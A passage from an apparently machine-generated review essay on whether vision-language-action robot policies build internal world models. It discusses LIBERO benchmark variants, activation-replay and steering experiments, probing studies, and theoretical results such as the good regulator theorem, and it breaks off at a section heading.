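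The last column averages 20 scores, one for each kind of change in each suite. Eight come from tests with moved objects or changed tasks. A policy that could only replay its training paths might fail all eight, pass the other twelve and still score 60 per cent. OpenVLA and π0.5 are one point apart in this column, but in the position test alone π0.5 averages 21 per cent and OpenVLA averages zero. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) therefore reports a separate score for each kind of change in each suite.

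Singh and Kanjilal found a further problem in the benchmark's code that can affect the scores for changed tasks. The usual test programs take the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes. The policy therefore receives the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would fail. Nobody has established which leaderboard entries this affects. In an independent re-evaluation that Singh and Kanjilal cite from an online discussion, π0.5 succeeded at 4 per cent of the changed tasks with the old instruction and 26 per cent with the new one. The position test does not have this problem because its instruction is supposed to stay the same.

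### Training on rearranged scenes

If policies memorise positions because the demonstrations hardly vary them, rearranging the demonstrations should help. Singh and Kanjilal did this with a simple calculation. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching the bowl, and moved the hand's path along with the object. Leaving out the hand's own orientation, the calculation is

h′ = o′ + R (h − o)

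where o and o′ are the object's old and new positions, h and h′ are the hand's, and R is the rotation between the object's old and new orientations. If the bowl moves 20 cm to the right without turning, the whole approach moves 20 cm to the right. They ran every new path in the simulator and kept it only if it completed the task.

This produced 132,610 training examples, most of them with objects and furniture in random places, so a single stored path no longer fits the data. The policy trained on these examples succeeded in 59 per cent of position trials, averaged over the suites. On changed tasks it succeeded in 52 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for π0.5 with the new instruction.

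However, a separate perception component, trained with labels from the simulator, gives RageVLA's policy a list of the objects and their positions, with a typical error under 3 mm. This list is a built-in model of the current scene, so RageVLA's success does not show that imitation training creates such a model. Singh and Kanjilal did not measure how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the list.

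They did test whether the policy uses the list. In LIBERO's original layouts, removing the list made no difference, and the policy still succeeded in 96.5 per cent of 200 trials. But when they gave each object on the list another object's position and left the camera images alone, success fell to 21.5 per cent. The policy probably uses the list when it is there and falls back on its other inputs when it is missing, though the removal test alone would have suggested that it ignores the list. The success rates do not show whether the hand reached for the false positions or just moved erratically.

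Varied training data helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA on over 20,000 additional examples, made by replaying recorded actions in altered scenes. They left out scenes with moved targets because they could not generate reliable movements for them. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under camera changes, which the new data included, but only from 68.7 to 77.6 per cent under layout changes. The recorded actions were correct in every added example, so the policy could fit the new data while still relying on stored positions.

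### Learning to act before learning instructions

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace the neglect of instructions to another imbalance in the data. Each demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction. Many VLAs generate actions with a separate part, the action expert, which starts with random weights. Xu and colleagues argue that the action expert learns to predict actions from the images alone and that its errors then damage the language abilities of the rest of the network.

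Their remedy is to train the action expert without any instructions first, while the pretrained vision-language network stays fixed, and to add language afterwards. They justify this by splitting the policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πᵖ(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

Here πᵖ(a | v) is the probability of action a given only the image v, and L measures how well the instruction ℓ fits that action. Suppose the image alone makes reaching for the soup and reaching for the butter equally likely. If the instruction fits the butter nine times better, the policy reaches for the butter 90 per cent of the time. But if the soup was the target in 99 per cent of similar training scenes, the policy still reaches for the soup 92 per cent of the time when given the same instruction. This suggests that the method needs varied scenes too. The network does not compute the two factors separately, but the experiments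 are consistent with this: the method still helped without large-scale pretraining, but much less with unfamiliar objects.

Averaged over LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests, the APT policy scored 27 per cent and π0.5 scored 11. That difference may be misleading, because the π0.5 figures match the leaderboard's. The re-evaluation with the new instructions gave π0.5 27 per cent on positions and 26 on tasks, which would remove almost all of APT's advantage. Xu and colleagues made a better comparison in a separate simulated pick-and-place test, where they trained the same design with and without the extra stage. Success with unfamiliar objects was 84 per cent with the extra stage and 56 without it.

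### Separating what to do from where to do it

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) designed a network that separates declarative knowledge (what things are and where they stand) from procedural knowledge (how to carry out a skill). Their policy, w²VLA, receives an object's name and a skill's name separately. A fixed vision-language network turns the object's name into a map of where the object appears in the image. The policy uses this map to determine where to act and the skill's name to determine what to do there.

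They trained policies on pairs such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards, with 16 demonstrations of each on a real robot. They then tested the swapped pairs, such as rotating the banana and moving the carrot backwards. A robot earned one point for choosing the right object, one for the right skill and one for completing the task. On the training pairs, w²VLA and π0.5 both scored about 95 per cent. On the new pairs, w²VLA scored 91.7 per cent and π0.5 scored 38.2 per cent.

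The 38.2 per cent is only 4.9 points above what a policy would score if it always chose the right object and always used the wrong skill. π0.5 mostly did that. Asked to rotate the banana, it would move the banana backwards, as in training. It had associated the skill with the object, much as other VLAs associate the target with the scene.

The separate inputs alone were not enough. Tsagkas and colleagues also hid the detailed image features half the time during training, so that the policy could not always predict the skill from the object's appearance. Without this hiding, its score on new pairs in one scenario fell from 94.4 to 58.3 per cent.

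Building in the objects' locations also leaves a policy vulnerable to changes in camera view. On LIBERO-Plus, Tsagkas and colleagues gave w²VLA the objects' true outlines from the simulator, because some of LIBERO's objects do not look like what their names describe. w²VLA scored 88.6 per cent on the standard tasks but 9.8 per cent with a different camera view. The policy had learned which hand movement goes with each place in the image, and that relationship changes when the camera moves.

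### Scores at the end of 2026

Standard LIBERO is now nearly saturated. *Beyond Which* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.9 per cent for W³H-VLA, which adds depth and shape information to π0.5. W³H-VLA scores 88.2 per cent on LIBERO-Plus and 62.2 per cent on LIBERO-PRO. The LIBERO-PRO figure covers four kinds of change and leaves out changes to the surroundings. If the four count equally, a policy that only replayed its learned paths could score 50 per cent while failing every position and task trial, so W³H-VLA must have passed at least 24 per cent of those trials. RageVLA averages about 69 per cent on the same four kinds.

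*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. It looks at the scene, reasons in words and then chooses the hand's next position. The model scored 74.4 per cent on standard LIBERO, well below the best VLAs. GPT-6 Astra, which had no LIBERO training in this comparison, reached 80.6 per cent at its highest reasoning setting.

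On LIBERO-PRO, however, Tang and colleagues' model scored 62.1 per cent, about the same as W³H-VLA. It succeeded at 57.4 per cent of new tasks in familiar scenes, more than twice the re-evaluated figure for π0.5. So a policy that scores higher on the standard test does not necessarily cope better with a new task.

### What failure and success leave open

A policy that fails when an object moves far may still have a model that works over short distances. Li and colleagues' definition allows for such local models. Singh and Kanjilal tested π0.5 with LIBERO-PRO files that shift only the target, in steps of 7 cm. Along one axis of the table, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to 91 after the first step, then to 60, 40, 11 and 0 at 35 cm.

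LIBERO's gripper opens to about 8 cm, so it would miss a target that had moved 14 cm if it followed the old path. π0.5 still succeeded in 60 per cent of those trials, so it must have adjusted its movements to the new position. It could have computed the reach from the target's location, or reused a movement from another task that happened to lead there. Either way, its poor score in the swap test does not mean that it replays one fixed path for each task.

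A failure can also come from a part of the system outside the model in question. When the camera moved, w²VLA still had the correct outline of the object, but it failed because it could no longer turn that outline into the right movement. A test can also include tasks that are impossible. At 35 cm, the target was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks, and RageVLA scored 44.5 per cent overall but 83 per cent on the tasks that were possible.

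Success after wider training is just as ambiguous, because more data also gives a policy more cases to store. RageVLA's training set contains about 1,000 examples per task. If the target's positions were spread evenly over a square 60 cm on a side, neighbouring examples would be about 2 cm apart. A lookup table that replayed the reach from the nearest example would often come close enough to grasp an object that looks the same from every side. It would need many more examples for objects that the gripper must approach from a particular angle.

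Stored cases would be less useful if the training positions had a gap, like the empty square in He and colleagues' cup experiment. If the gap were a strip 20 cm wide and the target stood in the middle, the nearest stored reach would miss by about 10 cm. A robot that still succeeded could not be relying on a table of complete reaches, though it might be combining short movements from a table.

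## Replaying one task's activations during another

A robot that reaches for where a bottle was before someone moved it behaves as if it had stored a path. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for such paths inside VLAs. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy during another. In the policy they studied most closely, the robot nearly always repeated the first task's movements. They conclude that VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", computations that reproduce a path through fixed points in the workspace whatever the cameras show. However, they replaced activations so close to the output that even a policy with an excellent model of the scene would have repeated the old movements.

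### Overwriting the last two layers

That policy was π0.5, whose action expert produces 50 future movements at a time. The expert has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and each can read from the vision-language network that processes the images and the instruction.

Suppose task A is to put a bowl on the stove and task B is to open a drawer. Grant and colleagues first ran task A and recorded the activations H of each layer ℓ at each step t. They then gave the policy B's scene and B's instruction, and at every step overwrote the last two layers at all 50 action positions:

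Hᴮ(ℓ, t) ← Hᴬ(ℓ, t) for ℓ = 16 and 17

They reasoned that if the recorded activations encode the idea of task A, the policy should go to wherever the relevant object is in the current scene. If the activations encode coordinates, the arm should repeat the path it took during task A.

To decide which had happened, they compared the action under replay, aₜ, with the actions from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

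Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜᴬ) − cos(aₜ, aₜᴮ)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive Δₜ means that the replayed action looks more like task A. The override rate leaves out near-ties, where Δₜ lies within 0.05 of zero:

override rate = P(Δₜ > 0.05, given that |Δₜ| > 0.05)

An action with a similarity of 0.62 to task A and 0.60 to task B is therefore dropped, not counted for A.

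| | Episodes | Override rate, ties excluded (per cent) | Task B completed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 5.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

Leaving out ties makes almost no difference for π0.5, where they make up 0.3 per cent of steps. For X-VLA they make up 60 per cent, and counting them lowers its rate to 39.5 per cent. GR00T's result depends on the quantity compared. Its rate was 6.7 per cent, even with ties included, when the comparison used the hand's velocity instead of the commanded action.

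As a control, π0.5's layers were overwritten with random numbers of the same overall size. Over 200 episodes, the actions resembled task A more than task B 45.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The random numbers disrupted the robot but did not make it perform task A, so the effect of replay depends on what the recorded activations contain.

### Why replay had to work

This does not tell us whether they contain coordinates or an idea, because by the last layer π0.5 has already turned whatever it represents into movements. The reason lies in how it generates actions. It uses flow matching, which starts from random noise ε and adds ten small corrections, v₁ to v₁₀, each computed from the output of the last layer. In the recorded run, the action was

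aᴬ = εᴬ + (v₁ + … + v₁₀) / 10

Overwriting the last layer brings back the same ten corrections. The action in scene B is then

a = εᴮ + (v₁ + … + v₁₀) / 10 = aᴬ + (εᴮ − εᴬ)

Apart from fresh noise, this result does not depend on scene B or its instruction. Grant and colleagues give the equation in an appendix about noise and report that replaying with the original noise reproduced the recorded action exactly.

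Even if a policy located every object to the millimetre and worked out a new reach each time, its last layer would still hold the commands for one particular reach. Replaying that layer's activations would repeat that reach in any scene. The 99.6 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that the policy relies on coordinates rather than an idea of the task.

SmolVLA's lower rate of 52.1 per cent fits this account. It is the average of two experiments, one that replayed activations in the action expert (78.6 per cent) and one that replayed them in the vision-language network (25.6 per cent). The researchers were also able to replace only part of what each SmolVLA layer passes on, so information about the current scene could still get through.

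They also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and replay overrode the current task in all 54 test episodes each time. They conclude that a shortage of demonstrations does not explain the binding to coordinates. But if replay is close to playing back a recording, we would expect it to work equally well however the policy was trained. They also predict that more varied training data will weaken the override, which is unlikely for these two layers for the same reason.

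The override rate is also a loose measure of whether the arm follows a path. When the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, so that the activations for lifting might come before those for reaching, the rate for one version of π0.5 fell only from 100 to 87 per cent. By a stricter measure, which compares whole paths, the hand's path was closer to task A in 87 per cent of 338 episodes, but in only 46 per cent of the 24 episodes from LIBERO's long tasks.

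### A real arm and a moved object

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. This time they reused the original noise. They replayed activations from stacking two blocks while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and then did the reverse.

| Trials in which the arm performed the replayed task | Blocks replayed | Toy replayed |
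|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No replay | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random numbers of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials that did not count, the arm also reached for the toy first, but failed to grasp it and then did something else.

They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air, or on another object if one was there. When the two blocks had changed places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

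The equation predicts that any policy will go to the old position during replay, because the recorded commands led there and the replay repeats them. This result therefore doesn't show that the policy stores coordinates. The trials without replay are more informative about the policy itself. When the researchers gave it the ordinary instruction and let it run normally, it reached the moved object, so it adjusted its reach to the object's position, at least over 10 to 15 cm. Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed coordinates belong to the replayed activations.

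### Weaker doses and earlier layers

An appendix tests partial replay, in which layers 16 and 17 keep some of their live activations:

h = (1 − α) h_live + α h_recorded

| Strength α | Episodes that followed task A | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

The mixing happens twice, so α understates how much of the live signal is replaced. If layer 17 passed on its input roughly unchanged, a strength of 0.25 would leave (1 − 0.25)² = 56 per cent of the live signal, and a strength of 0.5 would leave 25 per cent. The recorded task takes over somewhere between these values, as it would if the robot were averaging two sets of commands. The jump between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore doesn't require a switch that turns on a whole stored programme.

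The 96.4 per cent figure for OpenVLA-OFT combines results from replays at several depths, from the first layer to the last. The model passes images, instruction and actions through a single stack of layers, so overwriting a whole layer removes the current scene from everything that follows. Replay at early layers is therefore no more informative about early processing than replay at late layers.

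Replaying only the early layers would be more informative in π0.5, because the later layers of the action expert can still read the current scene from the vision-language network. Grant and colleagues give no override rate for this kind of replay. An experimenter could move the object by 12 cm and replay one early layer at a time. If the arm followed the object under replay at layer 3 but not at layer 12, the object's position would have to enter the commands somewhere between those layers.

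### Beliefs and commands

Edits at different depths can have opposite effects. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports edits to MolmoBot, another VLA with a separate action expert. In layer 9 of the action expert, the researchers changed the activations to those for a wrist turned 20 or 40 degrees from its true angle. The policy then commanded a turn in the opposite direction, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. If these activations were a command, the wrist should have turned by the full amount in the direction of the edit. When the researchers kept the edit in place throughout, the wrist ended up turned by roughly the full amount in the opposite direction.

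A policy that uses an estimate of its wrist angle should do this. If it estimates that the wrist has turned 20 degrees too far, it turns the wrist back. The study calls such an edit a change of belief, as opposed to a change of action. Its example of a change of action is an edit at layer 32 that opens or closes the gripper. The researchers had searched for activations that would flip the gripper command, so the search partly ensured that result.

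The wrist result is good evidence that the policy uses information about the wrist angle, because the direction of the response matches a specific prediction. But the action expert receives that angle as an input, and the angle describes the robot's own body, so the result does not show that the policy has learned a model of the objects around the robot.

The study also probed MolmoBot for facts about objects, without editing them. The researchers moved the target to many places on the work surface and fitted a linear probe to read its position from the vision-language network, which receives only images and words. On scenes held back from the fitting, the probe accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in position. Another linear probe detected contact between gripper and object with 91 per cent accuracy in ordinary runs. To check that it was not just detecting the stage of the task,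 the researchers put the object into the gripper early or removed it during a grasp, and the probe still did well above chance. Lu and colleagues' study of OpenVLA lacked such a test.

### Edits that leave the scene in play

Editing the activations at the instruction's words is a fairer test of what a task representation contains than replaying activations at the last two layers, because the images still reach the action expert. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, edited π0 this way. For each LIBERO task, Li averaged the activations at the instruction's words over 20 demonstrations. The average, T, has a separate vector for each word position and layer.

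Li then replaced the instruction with blanks and added T to the activations. Success in the three suites was 16 to 28 per cent with blanks alone and 81 to 94 per cent with T added. The average therefore contains most of what π0 needs from the instruction.

Two such averages can also be blended. For a new task that begins like task 1 and ends like task 2, Li changed the activations h at each step to

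h′ = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. At the start, the edit adds task 1 and subtracts task 2. Halfway through it vanishes, and by the end it has reversed. π0 could put cream cheese in a bowl and put a bowl on a cabinet, but usually failed to put cream cheese on a cabinet. On 20 recombined tasks of this kind, blending raised its success from 9 to 83 per cent.

The gain shows that π0 had learned the pieces separately and could join them, but much of the gain does not require access to the activations. Giving π0 the first task's instruction and switching to the second task's instruction halfway through raised success to 69 per cent.

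Li's most useful result on the question of coordinates came from scenes with swapped objects. In one scene, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle stood elsewhere within reach. When Li gave π0 the activations and instruction for moving the wine bottle, the arm picked up the orange juice. Across four tasks of this kind, the method succeeded 85 per cent of the time. When Li moved targets to places where no target had been in training, π0 and three other VLAs failed every trial, and the hand went to the target's old place.

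This is much better evidence for binding to coordinates than last-layer replay provides, because π0 could have used the live images to find the bottle and did not. In these policies, "wine bottle" seems to select a place more than an object. The finding agrees with LIBERO-PRO's position tests but may not apply to every VLA, since the π0.5 on the real arm did follow a moved object.

Grant and colleagues describe a similar edit to π0.5 in an appendix. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction to the activations in layer 2 of the vision-language network. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the true instruction. Comparable edits worked in three of the other four VLAs. The goal therefore seems to enter long before the layers they overwrote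 in the replay experiment. They did not test this edit with the objects moved, which would show whether the restored goal is an object or a place.

### Steering how a robot moves

Steering means changing activations while a policy runs in order to change its behaviour in a chosen way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered OpenVLA through individual units. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum,

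output = f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + fₘ(x) wₘ

where each w is a fixed list of numbers and each f(x) is a unit's activation for the current input. Every w makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely, so one can look for units whose top words have a common theme. Häon and colleagues chose groups of 10 or 20 units with words related to "fast" or "slow", and held their activations at a fixed value.

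On ten long LIBERO tasks, the hand moved 28 per cent farther on average when the researchers edited the "fast" units than when they edited the "slow" ones. Both edits used the same number of units at the same strength, so disruption alone does not easily explain the difference. OpenVLA apparently used meanings from its earlier language training to choose actions, although its robot training never labelled any movement as fast or slow. Editing units related to "up" raised the hand much more in late layers than in early ones.

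These edits change how the robot performs a movement, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenVLA represents a bowl's position or what a push would do to it. Speed is also comparatively easy to change, because many different changes inside a network could make an arm move farther, while few would make it miss a bowl by a chosen 2 cm.

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find cleaner features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list z in which only a few entries are not zero, and then rebuilds the original:

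z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b

W and b are learned, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Grant and colleagues used k = 64. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers hope that each entry of z will then stand for something recognisable, such as opening a drawer. If an entry does stand for opening a drawer, an experimenter can set it to zero and see whether the robot stops opening drawers.

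In tests on π0.5, an autoencoder could reconstruct its input accurately and still lose information the policy needed. When the autoencoder rebuilt the activations separately for each of the 50 action positions, success fell only from 90 to 81 per cent. When it rebuilt just the average over the positions, success fell to 3 per cent, although it reproduced over 95 per cent of the variation in its input. Averaging had removed the differences between positions, which π0.5 apparently needs to tell reaching from grasping.

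Depending on the VLA, removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task. In those cases, either the policy did not use the feature, or other features carried the same information.

### Instructions that are present but ignored

A direct way to find out whether a policy uses its instruction is to leave the instruction out. Grant and colleagues ran each VLA with a blank in its place:

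| Success rate (per cent) | Object suite, instruction | Object suite, blank | Goal suite, instruction | Goal suite, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so even a perfect policy would have to guess the task without the instruction. In the Object suite, a policy can often infer the task from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT does this almost perfectly, but SmolVLA's success in that suite fell from 89.2 per cent to zero without the instruction.

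A robot can also be affected by an instruction without following it. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

A linear probe on the late layers could nevertheless identify the kind of instruction, such as blank or negated, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Grant and colleagues conclude that the VLAs encode the instruction and use it only when the scene does not settle the task. The results with blank instructions are good evidence for the claim about when the VLAs use the instruction, except in SmolVLA. The probe result adds little, because a blank already differs from a sentence in the input, so the type of prompt would not count as "learned" in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

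*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) gives a better example of information that is present but badly used. Yin and Zhang tested VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, on the Goal suite. Its success rate fell from 98 to 47 per cent when they reworded the instructions without changing the tasks. Using eight of the ten tasks, they found 32 directions in the activations that separated original wordings from rewordings. When they removed those directions while the policy performed the other two tasks, its success rate with reworded instructions rose from 55 to 90 per cent in 20 episodes.

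Because this edit only removed information, it could not have supplied the correct task. The activations must already have encoded that task, but the effect of the unfamiliar wording interfered with it. Removing 32 random directions left the policy's actions as far from the correct ones as before.

Their results also show how much π0.5 depends on language when the scene is ambiguous. They added a second language encoder to π0.5, and when they gave the main network an instruction for a different task, success fell from 76 to 3 per cent.

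Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers where language influences the action. They gave π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 an altered instruction, for example with "left" changed to "right", and restored one layer's attention output to its value under the original instruction. The effect of layer ℓ is

effect(ℓ) = L(altered instruction, layer ℓ restored) − L(altered instruction)

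where L is the error in predicting the movement a person had demonstrated. Unlike Grant and colleagues' replay, this changes only the instruction, so the scene is the same in both runs.

Changed directions and blank instructions had large effects. Synonyms had little effect, as they should, but so did the names of objects that were not in the scene. This fits the view that the policies often infer the object from the images. Language had the most influence in early layers, most clearly in GR00T. How the effect varies across layers in π0.5 is uncertain because Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a faster estimate, which hardly correlated with the exact calculation for that model (0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T).

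L always measures error against the original demonstration, so it cannot distinguish understanding from confusion. A robot that correctly turned right when told "right" would have a large error, and so would one that moved at random. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that language affects the actions, not that the policies interpret it correctly.

### A target that the arm misses

The same gap can exist between seeing an object and reaching for it. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read object positions from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT. They ran the policy in 300 LIBERO-Plus episodes with altered layouts and compared the probe estimate's distance from the target with the hand's distance from the target when the gripper first closed.

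| Average distance from the target (cm) | Probe's estimate | Closing hand |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Failed episodes | 10.4 | 34.9 |

The paper's text gives the probe's error in failed episodes as 12.4 cm instead of 10.4, but the paper's overall averages fit 10.4 better. Either way, the probe's estimate was much closer to the target than the hand was. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy's perception is intact but that it fails to turn that perception into movement.

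"Intact" is too strong, because the probe's error was three times as large in failed episodes as in successful ones. An error of 10 cm is more than the width of LIBERO's open gripper, so a hand sent to the estimated position would often miss too. The hand's error is also bound to be large in failed episodes, because in many of them the gripper closed in the wrong place.

It is also unclear how much of the estimate comes from the policy. The probe was a network with four hidden layers, trained on 50,000 examples with true positions from the simulator, so it could have computed the positions from ordinary image features. Layer 8 was the earliest layer Zhang and colleagues tested, and the positions were slightly harder to decode from later layers. They report no comparison with a probe on the image features that enter the network.

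With these reservations, the failed episodes are a plausible case of information that is encoded but unused. The activations roughly encoded the target's position, but the hand closed about 35 cm away from it. Shifting the encoded position would help confirm this. If the hand followed the shift in successful episodes but not in failed ones, the policy would be using the position in some scenes and falling back on a stored movement in others.

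Zhang and colleagues instead used the probe in a separate program that corrects the robot's movements. The program checks whether the object rises with the hand, pushes the hand back after a failed grasp, and keeps it away from a spot where it has failed repeatedly. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 69.6 to 74.1 per cent without any change to the policy's weights. The gain shows that the probe's output is useful to a second controller, but it is weaker evidence that the positions are accurate. The program can detect some failures from the gripper alone, and keeping the hand away from a bad spot does not require the object's exact position.

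## When behaviour alone proves that an agent has a model

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that robots could do without the internal models that researchers now look for in VLAs, because a robot can use the world itself as its model. Others have tried to prove the opposite, that any agent able to do certain things must have a model, whatever its network looks like inside. The most precise of these proofs lets an experimenter work out the model from the agent's choices, without access to its activations. But it applies only to agents that can pursue a very wide range of goals, so it doesn't cover a robot that only opens doors.

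### Robots that look again

Brooks built the control systems of his mobile robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer moved the robot away from anything its sonar detected nearby. A second layer made it wander by choosing a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third looked for distant places and steered the robot toward them. A higher layer could override a lower layer's signals, but the lower layer kept running. No layer built a full map of the room, and no central program used such a map to make plans.

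Brooks had several reasons for this design. A stored description goes out of date when something moves, whereas a robot that looks again gets the current facts. Programs that reasoned about descriptions usually got them from people, who had already done the hard work of deciding which facts mattered. Evolution also took far longer to produce animals that move and sense their surroundings than to get from those animals to human reasoning, so Brooks inferred that moving and sensing are harder.

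The springy arm from the first section fits Brooks's view, and so do the ETH Zurich door policies that used the robot's posture as their memory.

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, replied that such successes come from tasks in which the agent can keep sensing the relevant signal. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some of these concern things that are absent or merely possible, and others depend on a property with no simple physical sign, such as being valuable. They argued that in both cases something inside the agent has to stand in for what its senses do not provide.

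Most of opening a door is not representation-hungry, but remembering a failed push is, because the door looks the same afterwards. The robot could record the push very simply, though, with a single stored "already pushed" flag or a change of posture. Clark and Toribio's argument therefore supports the claim that the robot has some kind of stand-in for the push, but not the claim that it has a model that predicts how the door will move.

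### The good regulator theorem

Two decades before Brooks's paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator observes the state S of a system and chooses an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning it minimises the entropy H(Z). For a robot at a door, S might be the hinge side, R a pull along one of two arcs, and Z whether the door opens. A robot that always picks the right arc always gets the same outcome, so H(Z) = 0.

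The proof shows that the simplest of the best possible regulators takes one fixed action in each state. Suppose that a best possible regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state. If the two actions led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. The two actions must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the regulator can drop one of them. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises the result by calling this simplest regulator a homomorphic image of the system, which is roughly a simplified copy in which several states may share one action.

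The theorem is much weaker than its slogan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that it only establishes that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and such a policy may take the same action in every state. If the same gentle pull opens every door, the simplest good regulator always makes that pull, and its "model" does not distinguish one door from another. The theorem's measure of success is also odd, since the outcomes have zero entropy even when a robot reliably leaves every door shut.

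Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only the simplest regulators, not every good one. They prove a version that covers all of them, including agents that cannot observe their whole environment. Let x be the agent's internal state and y the state of its environment. An observer first decides which pairs (x, y) count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these pairs form a non-empty set C that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret the agent, when it is in state x, as believing that the environment is in one of the states

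ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in C }

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new sensor readings. After each step, the new set contains every state that the old beliefs and the new reading leave possible.

However, the resulting model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can interpret it as believing that the door is somewhere in the range that counts as held open, but this belief never changes. By contrast, the estimating controller described earlier stores a radius, so an observer can attribute different beliefs to it at a narrow door and a wide one. Virgo and colleagues accept that a model attributed in this way belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent. Their theorem covers both agents like the doorstop and agents whose beliefs change with the evidence, so an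 experimenter cannot tell from successful regulation which kind an agent is.

### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues make a much stronger assumption about what the agent can do and reach a more specific conclusion. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function, which they write P_ss′(a) for a move from state s to state s′ under action a.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they don't change over time. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A real door violates several of these assumptions, since its angle varies continuously, the robot cannot see its mass, and the robot cannot repair a handle it has snapped.

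The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses each action based on its goal and the history so far. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or to take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and sequences can be joined with "or". For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

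The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal ψ of depth up to n, it must satisfy

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability with which any policy achieves ψ)

This is the regret bound, and δ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. For n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy then determines an estimate P̂_ss′(a) whose error satisfies

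|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[ 2 P_ss′(a) (1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets the bound for deep enough goals. But its model of rare events may still be poor. If a latch jams once in a thousand presses, then at depth 21 even a perfect agent's estimate could be off by 0.01, ten times the true probability.

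### A latch that opens seven times in ten

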